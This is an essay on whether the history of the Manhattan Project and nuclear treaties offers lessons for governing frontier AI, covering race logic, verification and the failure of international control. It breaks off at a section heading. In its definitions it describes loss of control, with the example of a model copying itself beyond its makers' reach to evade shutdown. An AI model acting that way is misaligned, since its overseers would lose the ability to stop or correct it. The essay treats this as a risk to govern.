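# The AI race and the Manhattan Project: what the history of nuclear treaties does and does not show

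## What is being compared, and what does "the day after" mean?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947. Politicians, company heads and scholars now cite the project as a model or a warning for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

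Some people who compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project have in mind the wartime project itself, with its crash spending and its fear of Germany. Others mean the long arms race with the Soviet Union, or the treaties by which governments later limited the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between them, the works cover early development, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. A lesson from one of these areas may not hold in another.

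### The project and its bottleneck

Scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that an "extremely powerful bomb" might follow. Roosevelt feared that Germany was already working on one and formed an advisory committee, which first met that October. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the Army Corps of Engineers, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves, joined the effort after the United States entered the war. Groves ran three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee for enriching uranium, Hanford in Washington State for making plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the bombs.

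The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That was a little under one per cent of what the United States spent on the war, and about a third of what it spent on tanks. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but this understates how many people worked on the project because turnover was high. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945, very few of whom knew what they were making.

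On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. By the National Park Service's count, more than 200,000 people had died as a direct result of the two bombings by the end of the year.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. This is the substance in which a chain reaction can run fast enough to explode, and no nuclear weapon works without it. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two differ only in their number of neutrons, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate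 them. A plant has to exploit their very slight difference in mass, repeating the process many times. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, and Oak Ridge pursued three at once. Plutonium was made at Hanford, where reactors turned some of their uranium fuel into plutonium and chemical plants then extracted it.

Both routes were slow, and neither yielded enough for a bomb until the middle of 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 per cent of the budget went on the plants that made fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, which films and books dwell on. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, testifying that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Fissile material was still so scarce after the Trinity test that Oppenheimer suggested recasting the uranium meant for Hiroshima into several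 bombs of the plutonium-type design, which needed less material per bomb. Groves refused because of the delay this would cause.

Producing fissile material remained a bottleneck after the war. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) still described it as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. This is lucky for anyone who wants to limit such weapons, because inspectors can look for the material and weigh it.

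### The terms on the AI side

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model here is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year. Some writers also include danger in the definition. Hatz, for example, uses the term for highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities.

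Compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models, is the closest equivalent to fissile material. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review would control the supply of advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. But unlike highly enriched uranium, which has few uses, the same chips can serve a weapons programme, a hospital or a film studio.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It goes beyond "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI at about the human level. Since September 2026, American officials have used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, which makes it hard to tell what their statements cover. The comparison with 1945 depends on the narrow sense, because AI that capable might be decisive for whoever has it first.

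Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. For example, a company might order a model to shut down after the model has already copied itself to computers the company cannot reach. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but it has no aims of its own. AI therefore poses two separate dangers, that a rival will have the technology and that no one will be able to control it.

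Fear of a rival drives race logic, the argument that one must build a dangerous technology quickly because the other side will otherwise have it first. The Einstein letter of 1939 is the classic case, and people now make the argument about AI in almost the same words. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress by the commission that reviews US economic and security relations with China, which recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Gibbons also cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Race logic depends on two claims that can be accepted or rejected separately: the factual claim that the rival is close or soon will be, and the judgement that the rival having the technology first would be worse than the risks of hurrying.

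Scholars disagree about whether "arms race" is the right name. Most of those in Hatz's review avoid it for AI as a whole and prefer "technology race", because they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with military uses among many others. Hatz still thinks the nuclear comparison is worth making. On this view, a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be instructive if we can say exactly which difference makes it fail.

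### Oppenheimer's reply

The phrase "the day after" comes from an old clip of Oppenheimer near the end of Jon Else's documentary *The Day After Trinity*, released in January 1981. The film tells Oppenheimer's life largely through interviews with people who worked at Los Alamos. In the clip, according to the hand-corrected transcript, American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity*, an interviewer first asks what American atomic policy should be. Oppenheimer declines to answer, saying he is not close enough to the facts. The government had taken away his security clearance in 1954. The interviewer then asks about Senator Robert Kennedy's proposal that President Lyndon Johnson open talks to halt the spread of nuclear weapons. "It's 20 years too late," Oppenheimer replies, and adds that it "should have been done the day after Trinity."

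*Remembering the Trinity Test, Seventy-Five Years Later* (2020), from the American Institute of Physics, has the slightly different wording "about twenty years too late", but the meaning is the same. It places the interview only towards the end of Oppenheimer's life. The exchange must have taken place between January 1965, when Kennedy entered the Senate, and February 1967, when Oppenheimer died.

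The proposal was very probably the one in Kennedy's Senate speech of 23 June 1965, which survives in abridged form as RFK Human Rights' *Controlling the spread of nuclear weapons* (1965). Kennedy urged the government to begin negotiating a treaty against the spread of the bomb at once with the Soviet Union and others. He gave the speech three weeks before the twentieth anniversary of Trinity, which fits Oppenheimer's reply. But Kennedy returned to the subject that October, in another *Senate Speech* (1965) on the RFK Human Rights site, so Oppenheimer may have been thinking of either speech or of the campaign in general.

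Oppenheimer's reply is best read as a claim about timing, that the chance of agreement was greatest at the start and shrank afterwards. Taken literally, it describes something that could not have happened. On 17 July 1945 the United States was still at war with Japan and the test was a secret, so talks that day would have meant revealing a weapon that the army was about to use. Governments also did not wait twenty years to discuss the matter. From 1946 they debated international control, the idea that a world body should own or run all dangerous nuclear activities, at the United Nations, and failed to agree. Oppenheimer knew this well, because he had argued for international control in public.

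His brother Frank, also a physicist at Los Alamos, gives a reason for thinking so in the same film. He recalls that just after the war there were "no vested interests" and "no manufacturers of atomic bombs", and one could speak of a fresh start. Later, he says, everybody came to regard the bomb as just another weapon. His account of why delay is harmful is plausible, but he was looking back after more than thirty years, and it cannot show that earlier talks would have succeeded.

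If an agreement has to be in force when the technology arrives, most of the work must be done beforehand. From here on, "day-after framework" means an agreement that governments reach early enough for it to govern a decisive technology as soon as it exists. It sets out limits, parties, checks, penalties and a trigger.

### From the speech to five tests

The six steps in Kennedy's speech illustrate what such an agreement contains. Most are examples of arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons between states that remain rivals. One was a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear forces at their existing levels. Neither country would have had to trust the other's intentions or give up a weapon it already had. That demands much less than international control, under which states would hand over the dangerous activities altogether.

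The freeze was an answer to what students of international politics call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so both arm. If one country builds more bombers because it fears an attack, its neighbour sees the bombers but cannot tell that they were built out of fear. The neighbour builds more too, and the first country then has more reason to worry than when it began. By 1965, as Kennedy described it, each side had more than enough weapons to destroy the other and could never acquire enough to prevent its own destruction.

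A limit helps with the dilemma only if there is verification, meaning a way for each party to tell whether the others are keeping to it. Kennedy wanted zones free of nuclear weapons, with "appropriate machinery for the verification of these pledges", and a stronger International Atomic Energy Agency, the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency's system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. For example, an inspector may measure the uranium at an enrichment plant and compare the result with the operator's records. A shortfall could mean that someone has diverted material to weapons.

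The speech and Oppenheimer's reply are the basis for five tests of any agreement on a decisive technology. The tests were made for this comparison. Neither man drew up such a list, and no treaty body has adopted it. A reader who thinks one of the tests is too strict can drop it and see what changes.

1. There is a written limit. The text has to name something that the parties may not do, or may do only up to a stated amount. Kennedy's treaty would have forbidden nuclear powers to pass on weapons and other states to acquire them. A declaration that a technology should be safe, or under human control, does not pass unless it also lays down what that rules out.

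2. The limit binds the states able to build the technology. In 1965 the hard case was China, which had tested its first bomb the year before. Kennedy thought that preventing the spread of the bomb without China might prove impossible in the long run, but also that the others should not wait for it before starting. In AI, private companies build the frontier models, so a state passes this test only if its promise also holds for the companies under its jurisdiction.

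3. The parties can check compliance. The check need not catch everything. It has to make a violation large enough to matter likely to come to light while the others still have time to respond.

4. A breach has consequences. These may be sanctions, loss of access to materials or chips, or the right of the other parties to withdraw and resume their own programmes. Where nothing follows from cheating, a government that suspects it is back with race logic.

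5. The parties have settled in advance what happens when the capability appears. This is the test that comes from Oppenheimer, and the agreement must answer two things: what event sets the rules in motion, and who then has to do what. For the bomb the event could hardly have been plainer, since a nuclear device either explodes or it does not. Superintelligence may have no equivalent of the flash in the desert, in which case the negotiators would have to choose a sign beforehand, such as a result on an agreed examination of a model's abilities, and accept that they might choose badly.

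## Was the Manhattan Project really a race?

It was a race for about three years. German scientists had discovered fission, and the German army had a uranium project running before the American government had spent more than a few thousand dollars on uranium research. By the middle of 1942, Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, just as the United States committed itself to building one. The British and Americans were not certain that Germany had given up until the spring of 1945. The argument for racing depends on the rival being close, and the Allies' belief that Germany was close was reasonable at first but became false when they had very little means of checking it.

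### An even start

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian refugee who later drafted the Einstein letter, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron hits a nucleus and frees more neutrons, which hit further nuclei. Nobody yet knew of a substance in which this would work, but Szilard saw that it might lead to a bomb. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret.

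Fission supplied the missing process. When news of its discovery reached the United States in January 1939, Szilard set out to persuade the few physicists likely to think of a chain reaction to keep quiet about it. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a bad cold delayed him, and by then Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each had the idea, all within about a week. Fermi agreed to keep quiet after some argument. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

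Two days later a Hamburg chemist, Paul Harteck, and his assistant wrote to the German War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. On 29 April a Berlin conference called by a different ministry recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how these two initiatives competed until September, when the army took over within days of the outbreak of war and brought in Werner Heisenberg, the country's best-known theoretical physicist.

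Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work as a moderator, which slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. He also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on the element later named plutonium. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His colleagues turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

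Szilard's secrecy campaign may have made little difference. Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and as Ord points out, the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's paper too. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, credits Szilard with several important correct predictions but, according to Hatz's summary, finds that the secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best.

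The Einstein letter of August 1939 was therefore right about Germany, though it rested on little evidence. Part of that evidence was the position of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist with close ties to the German government. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that he would have known such a weapon was possible. Roosevelt reportedly told the adviser who brought him the letter, "What you are after is to see that the Nazis don't blow us up." His new committee then spent $6,000 on graphite and other supplies, but American interest in a bomb became serious only in 1941. For that reason, *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) plays down Einstein's responsibility for the Manhattan Project.

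### Opposite decisions

The stronger push came from Britain. Early in 1940 two refugees from the Nazis, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need if fast neutrons drove the reaction. Their answer was "a pound or two", whereas a French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons the year before. In a secret memorandum they argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten to use a similar one, and that Britain should start work on a bomb even if it never meant to attack with it. Frisch later said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

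The memorandum led to an expert committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The head of the American uranium committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. By October the report had reached Roosevelt through Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research. In March 1942 the president wrote that time was "very much of the essence".

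The MAUD committee got the physics right but greatly underestimated the cost. It expected a plant able to make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and by Ord's reckoning the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. The Germans overestimated the difficulty. Heisenberg's group had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, according to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. They thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. Gottstein worked for two decades at the institute Heisenberg directed and writes to defend him, so his account of Heisenberg's motives needs some caution, but his account of the technical judgement agrees with what other historians report. When Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe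 that the bomb was nuclear.

The German decision came in two steps. In December 1941, with the army stuck outside Moscow and the economy under strain, the head of army research told the institutes that uranium work had to be certain of an application "in the foreseeable future". A conference on 16 December then cut the army's funding and returned control to a civilian research council. On 6 June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the minister in charge of arms production, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a reactor. Reed treats this meeting as the turning point, but *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says that it only confirmed what the army had already decided.

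Until then the Germans had not been far behind. In April 1942 one of their experimental reactors produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. Afterwards they quickly fell further behind. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the Germans never achieved one. They also seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb of the kind Frisch and Peierls had described. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history of the programme, Reed (2025) blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other things.

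American fear of a German bomb peaked just as the danger receded. On 22 June 1942, sixteen days after Heisenberg's meeting with Speer, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned Bush that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that German scientists knew what his own people knew. This was roughly true, but he could not infer from it what the German government would decide to fund. His alarm was probably sincere, and it also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

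### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and several others. They discussed, among other things, whether a fission explosion could set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Teller realised that the heat might also start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. If that reaction could sustain itself, a single test would burn up the world.

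Oppenheimer took this to Compton, whose later account appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. As he remembered it, then, a leader of the project believed this danger would have justified losing the race.

The theorists went back to their calculations and soon convinced themselves, Teller included, that a bomb could not set the atmosphere on fire. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. In a patch of very hot air, some nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, which adds energy. At the same time, electrons give off radiation, which carries energy away because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

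Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed the worst case, that nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6. That minimum occurred at a temperature that no bomb then planned could have produced over a large enough volume of air. Even so, the report mentions a remote chance that the burning might take a more complicated form, and recommends further work.

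Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have called off the test if the risk had come out above three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. This seems right, because comparing energy gains with losses shows how far a process is from being possible but doesn't give the odds of it happening. The more serious risk was that the argument itself contained a mistake.

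By the night of the Trinity test, the scientists were joking about whether the explosion would destroy the world. Fermi took bets on it, which at first annoyed Groves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Groves later decided that the betting had calmed people's nerves.

Ord gives the scientists credit for taking the fear seriously and assigning very good people to it. He objects that secrecy kept out independent reviewers, that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer, and that a handful of people in one country settled the question for everyone else. American weapons scientists got a related calculation badly wrong in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb's fuel would contribute nothing, so they expected a yield of 5 megatons, and the bomb yielded about three times as much. The race also meant that stopping work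 at Los Alamos would not have been enough if Teller had been right. A German test would have been just as deadly as an American one, so somebody would have had to warn the enemy.

### How the Allies found out

The Allies did surprisingly little spying in Germany, given that fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, well over a year after the German decision. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943, the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb. They could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were working on one, and they saw no sign of the huge factories it would require.

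Groves would not treat the British conclusion as final. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he too thought a German atomic weapon unlikely. But the Germans were said to have enough uranium and had taken an early interest in the problem, and he wanted these facts explained away first. Because it is hard to prove that a secret programme does not exist, almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have met this standard. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty was also convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

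Other officials changed how they described the race sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." In June he told some of them that there had been a serious race early in the effort.

Firm evidence about the German project came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that Groves had created in 1943 to follow the Allied armies and seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. After finding nothing in Italy, it moved on to France with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head. In Paris the mission found a University of Strasbourg catalogue that listed von Weizsäcker among the staff. The Allies took Strasbourg in late November 1944, and in von Weizsäcker's office Alsos found letters and files that named the project's institutes and its leader. Goudsmit concluded that Germany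 had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

Even Goudsmit wanted confirmation, which came on 23 April 1945, when American troops reached the village of Haigerloch and found the last German reactor in a wine cellar. It had never sustained a chain reaction. Preston (2017) says that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany's surrender. That is true if knowing means being certain, but governments usually have to act without certainty, and the people in charge had had good reason to doubt the threat for well over a year.

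### Why the work went on

The Manhattan Project grew as the threat of a German bomb receded. It spent about half of its money in 1944, the year after the British had dismissed the German effort. Employment peaked that June, the month in which Stimson referred to the race in the past tense. In 1942 the project had to produce a bomb before Germany did, but by 1945 its deadline had become the end of the war.

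Much of the reason was Japan. As early as June 1943, Bush had told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. The bomb had been meant to deter a German one, but it was becoming a weapon to use against a country that had none. Wellerstein argues that this is why scientists such as Szilard appear to have changed their minds, when their views had stayed much the same and the purpose of the work had changed.

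The Soviet Union was also a consideration, although it was an ally. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a Los Alamos dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. The timing of the Trinity test is better evidence that the Soviets mattered. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and his government wanted to know beforehand whether the bomb worked.

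The money already spent was another reason to continue. In the spring of 1945 Szilard went to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. According to Szilard, Byrnes said that the country had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Politicians had a real worry about a future investigation, even though economists call this reasoning the sunk-cost fallacy, because money already spent is gone whatever one does next.

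Two-thirds of the spending had gone on building plants, and by 1945 the plants were running. Each further month of work cost little compared with what had already been spent, and it brought a finished weapon closer. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Those who had qualms most often stayed because they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

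### Three protests

Late in 1944, once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, Rotblat told his superior that he had no further reason to be at Los Alamos and asked to go home. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the dates in it were false, and they let him leave on condition that he did not discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Because he had to keep his reasons secret, nobody else at Los Alamos could have learned from his example at the time.

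In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, sent the Franck Report to Stimson's department. Its members asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. They were mainly concerned about what would follow the war. They wrote that other countries could catch up within a few years, so safety would depend on an international agreement, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had made a similar case to Roosevelt and Churchill the year before.

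The government asked four senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, whether any harmless demonstration could bring Japan to surrender. They considered several ideas and reluctantly reported that they could not propose one. The question and their answer were about ending the war and did not address the Franck committee's main concern, the arms race afterwards.

Szilard then drew up a petition to Truman, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test. He and 69 other project scientists asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had first told Japan the full terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They also asked the president to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. The Allies' Potsdam Declaration of 26 July called on Japan to surrender but did not mention a new weapon. Ord thinks the petition's main effect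 was to turn Groves against its signers.

The scientists organised all three protests only when the bomb was almost ready. For years, the project's rules had discouraged them from discussing policy, and Roosevelt had deliberately kept such questions to a group of six.

### Spies and the four-year lead

Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that American secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany. The important leaks, however, went to the Soviet Union. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, two months after the report was completed and at about the time American scientists were learning of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team, supplied detailed information on the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a young American, independently did the same.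 By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material came to 10,000 typed pages.

Some of what the spies sent corrected mistakes by Soviet physicists, who had believed that a reactor would need enriched uranium because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator. In 1943 they learned from the spies that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and they quickly found that arranging it in a lattice of lumps would work. They also learned that such a reactor would make plutonium. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet program one or two years.

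Secrecy itself also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of leading American scientists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb was possible at all, and Stalin promptly expanded his programme.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. American forecasts had varied. Bush and his deputy James Conant thought in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, and the Franck committee said much the same. Groves spoke of up to twenty years. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The scientists, who judged by how hard the physics was, came much closer than the officials who expected secrecy and Soviet backwardness to delay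 a bomb.

Ord argues that if even Los Alamos could not keep its secrets, key ideas from a leading AI project would probably reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A developer that put off safety work until its powerful AI was nearly finished would then have almost no time for it. Ord concludes that developers have to work on safety and capability at the same time. He grants that the Soviet Union may have been unusually well placed to spy, because it already had a network in place and many sympathisers abroad who wanted no payment.

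The inference is sound for ideas, but the bomb itself took much longer to copy. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the country was short of uranium and had to build its own reactors and factories. The Americans therefore had a monopoly for four years despite losing nearly all their important secrets. How much of a lead remains after a leak depends on how much the rival still has to build.

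### Starting and not stopping

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner and later a famous whistleblower, thought the atomic scientists had been caught up in a race that did not exist. He recognised the error because he had made it himself. In the late 1950s he worked on American plans to counter a supposedly vast Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and in 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had only four of them. *Are you really in a race?* uses both cases to warn people who might one day urge a sprint to advanced AI for fear of China. It argues that the scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. A peacetime Congress would hardly have paid for a Manhattan Project, and a bomb that arrived after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been easier to control. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail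 to build a bomb.

Ord accepts that the Germans never came close but still thinks racing them was reasonable. They had started early and had the industrial capacity, since they spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. They lacked scientists because half of the country's leading nuclear physicists had emigrated, but nobody in 1940 could be sure this would be decisive. Wellerstein also finds the fears of the period up to 1942 largely justified.

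*Are you really in a race?* and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because the paper judges the decision by how things turned out and Ord by what people could have known. Ord's standard is fairer for a choice made under uncertainty, and by that standard the decision to start was defensible. An unopposed German bomb would have been a catastrophe, and there was real evidence that Germany was trying to build one. The decade of delay is also a guess. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* imagines a delay of several years, after which several countries would have had the bomb at about the same time. Britain had a workable plan by 1941, and Moscow had a summary of it within weeks, so the idea would not have gone away if the United States had abstained.

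But what people could have known depended partly on how hard they looked. In 1942 the Americans committed to an enormous industrial project while largely guessing at what Germany was doing, even though Compton's alarmed memorandum had called for more intelligence. Even a modest intelligence effort begun that summer might have led them to conclude a year earlier what the British concluded at the end of 1943.

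The decision not to stop is harder to defend on the original grounds. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb to counter a German one, and by the end of 1944 there was no German bomb to counter. By then there were other reasons to continue, including a weighty one, the war with Japan. But Roosevelt and his advisers had never said what would happen to the project if the German threat disappeared, so nobody had to make a new case for continuing when it did.

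It is unclear how much a halt in late 1944 would have achieved. The American plants existed, and Soviet agents had already sent a good deal of what Moscow needed to know. But the Soviet programme was still small, and Moscow had not yet seen proof that the weapon worked.

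## Why did the first attempt at international control fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether American disarmament or international control should come first. The United States would not give up its bombs until an international body controlled the world's uranium and could punish violations. The Soviet Union would not open its territory to such a body while the Americans still had bombs, and in any case Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it.

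### Bohr's warning

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the scientists at Los Alamos, took the idea of international control to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. He thought the bomb would start an arms race after the war unless Britain and the United States told the Soviet Union about it and opened talks. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he asked for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to the plants already built.

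Churchill was hostile, and wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Roosevelt was friendly, and Bohr came away believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a secret note, now known as the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. In it they rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project in order to seek an agreement on control. They also agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

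Bohr's proposal would have given away less than Churchill feared, because Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. He would have learned from the proposal that his allies were willing to discuss the bomb with him.

Some senior American officials had similar ideas. At the end of September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised Stimson that the United States should share its atomic science with all countries, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and accept inspections by an international organisation. Hardly anyone developed the idea further before Hiroshima, because very few people knew about the bomb and those who did were busy ending the war and founding the United Nations.

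### From a covenant to a commission

Stimson changed his mind more than once. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt not to give the Soviets atomic information without a real concession in return, such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he saw that Stalin would never make such a concession, and he had become more worried about the bomb itself. In a memorandum of 11 September, he proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would refrain from developing a bomb, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. He suggested no inspections or penalties. When the cabinet discussed the memorandum later that month, just before he retired, some of those present thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb.

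The public was also conflicted. In surveys that September, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly committed themselves to international control. They gave three reasons: the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", there could be no adequate military defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, pressure at home pushed Truman into this commitment before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

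Byrnes had expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. When it did not, he took up Bush's plan to reach control in stages. Countries would first exchange basic science and then admit UN inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In Moscow in December 1945, Stalin agreed to a commission on the subject. The UN General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, in its first resolution. Byrnes had kept some powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his planning, and they resented it enough to undermine him.

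### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

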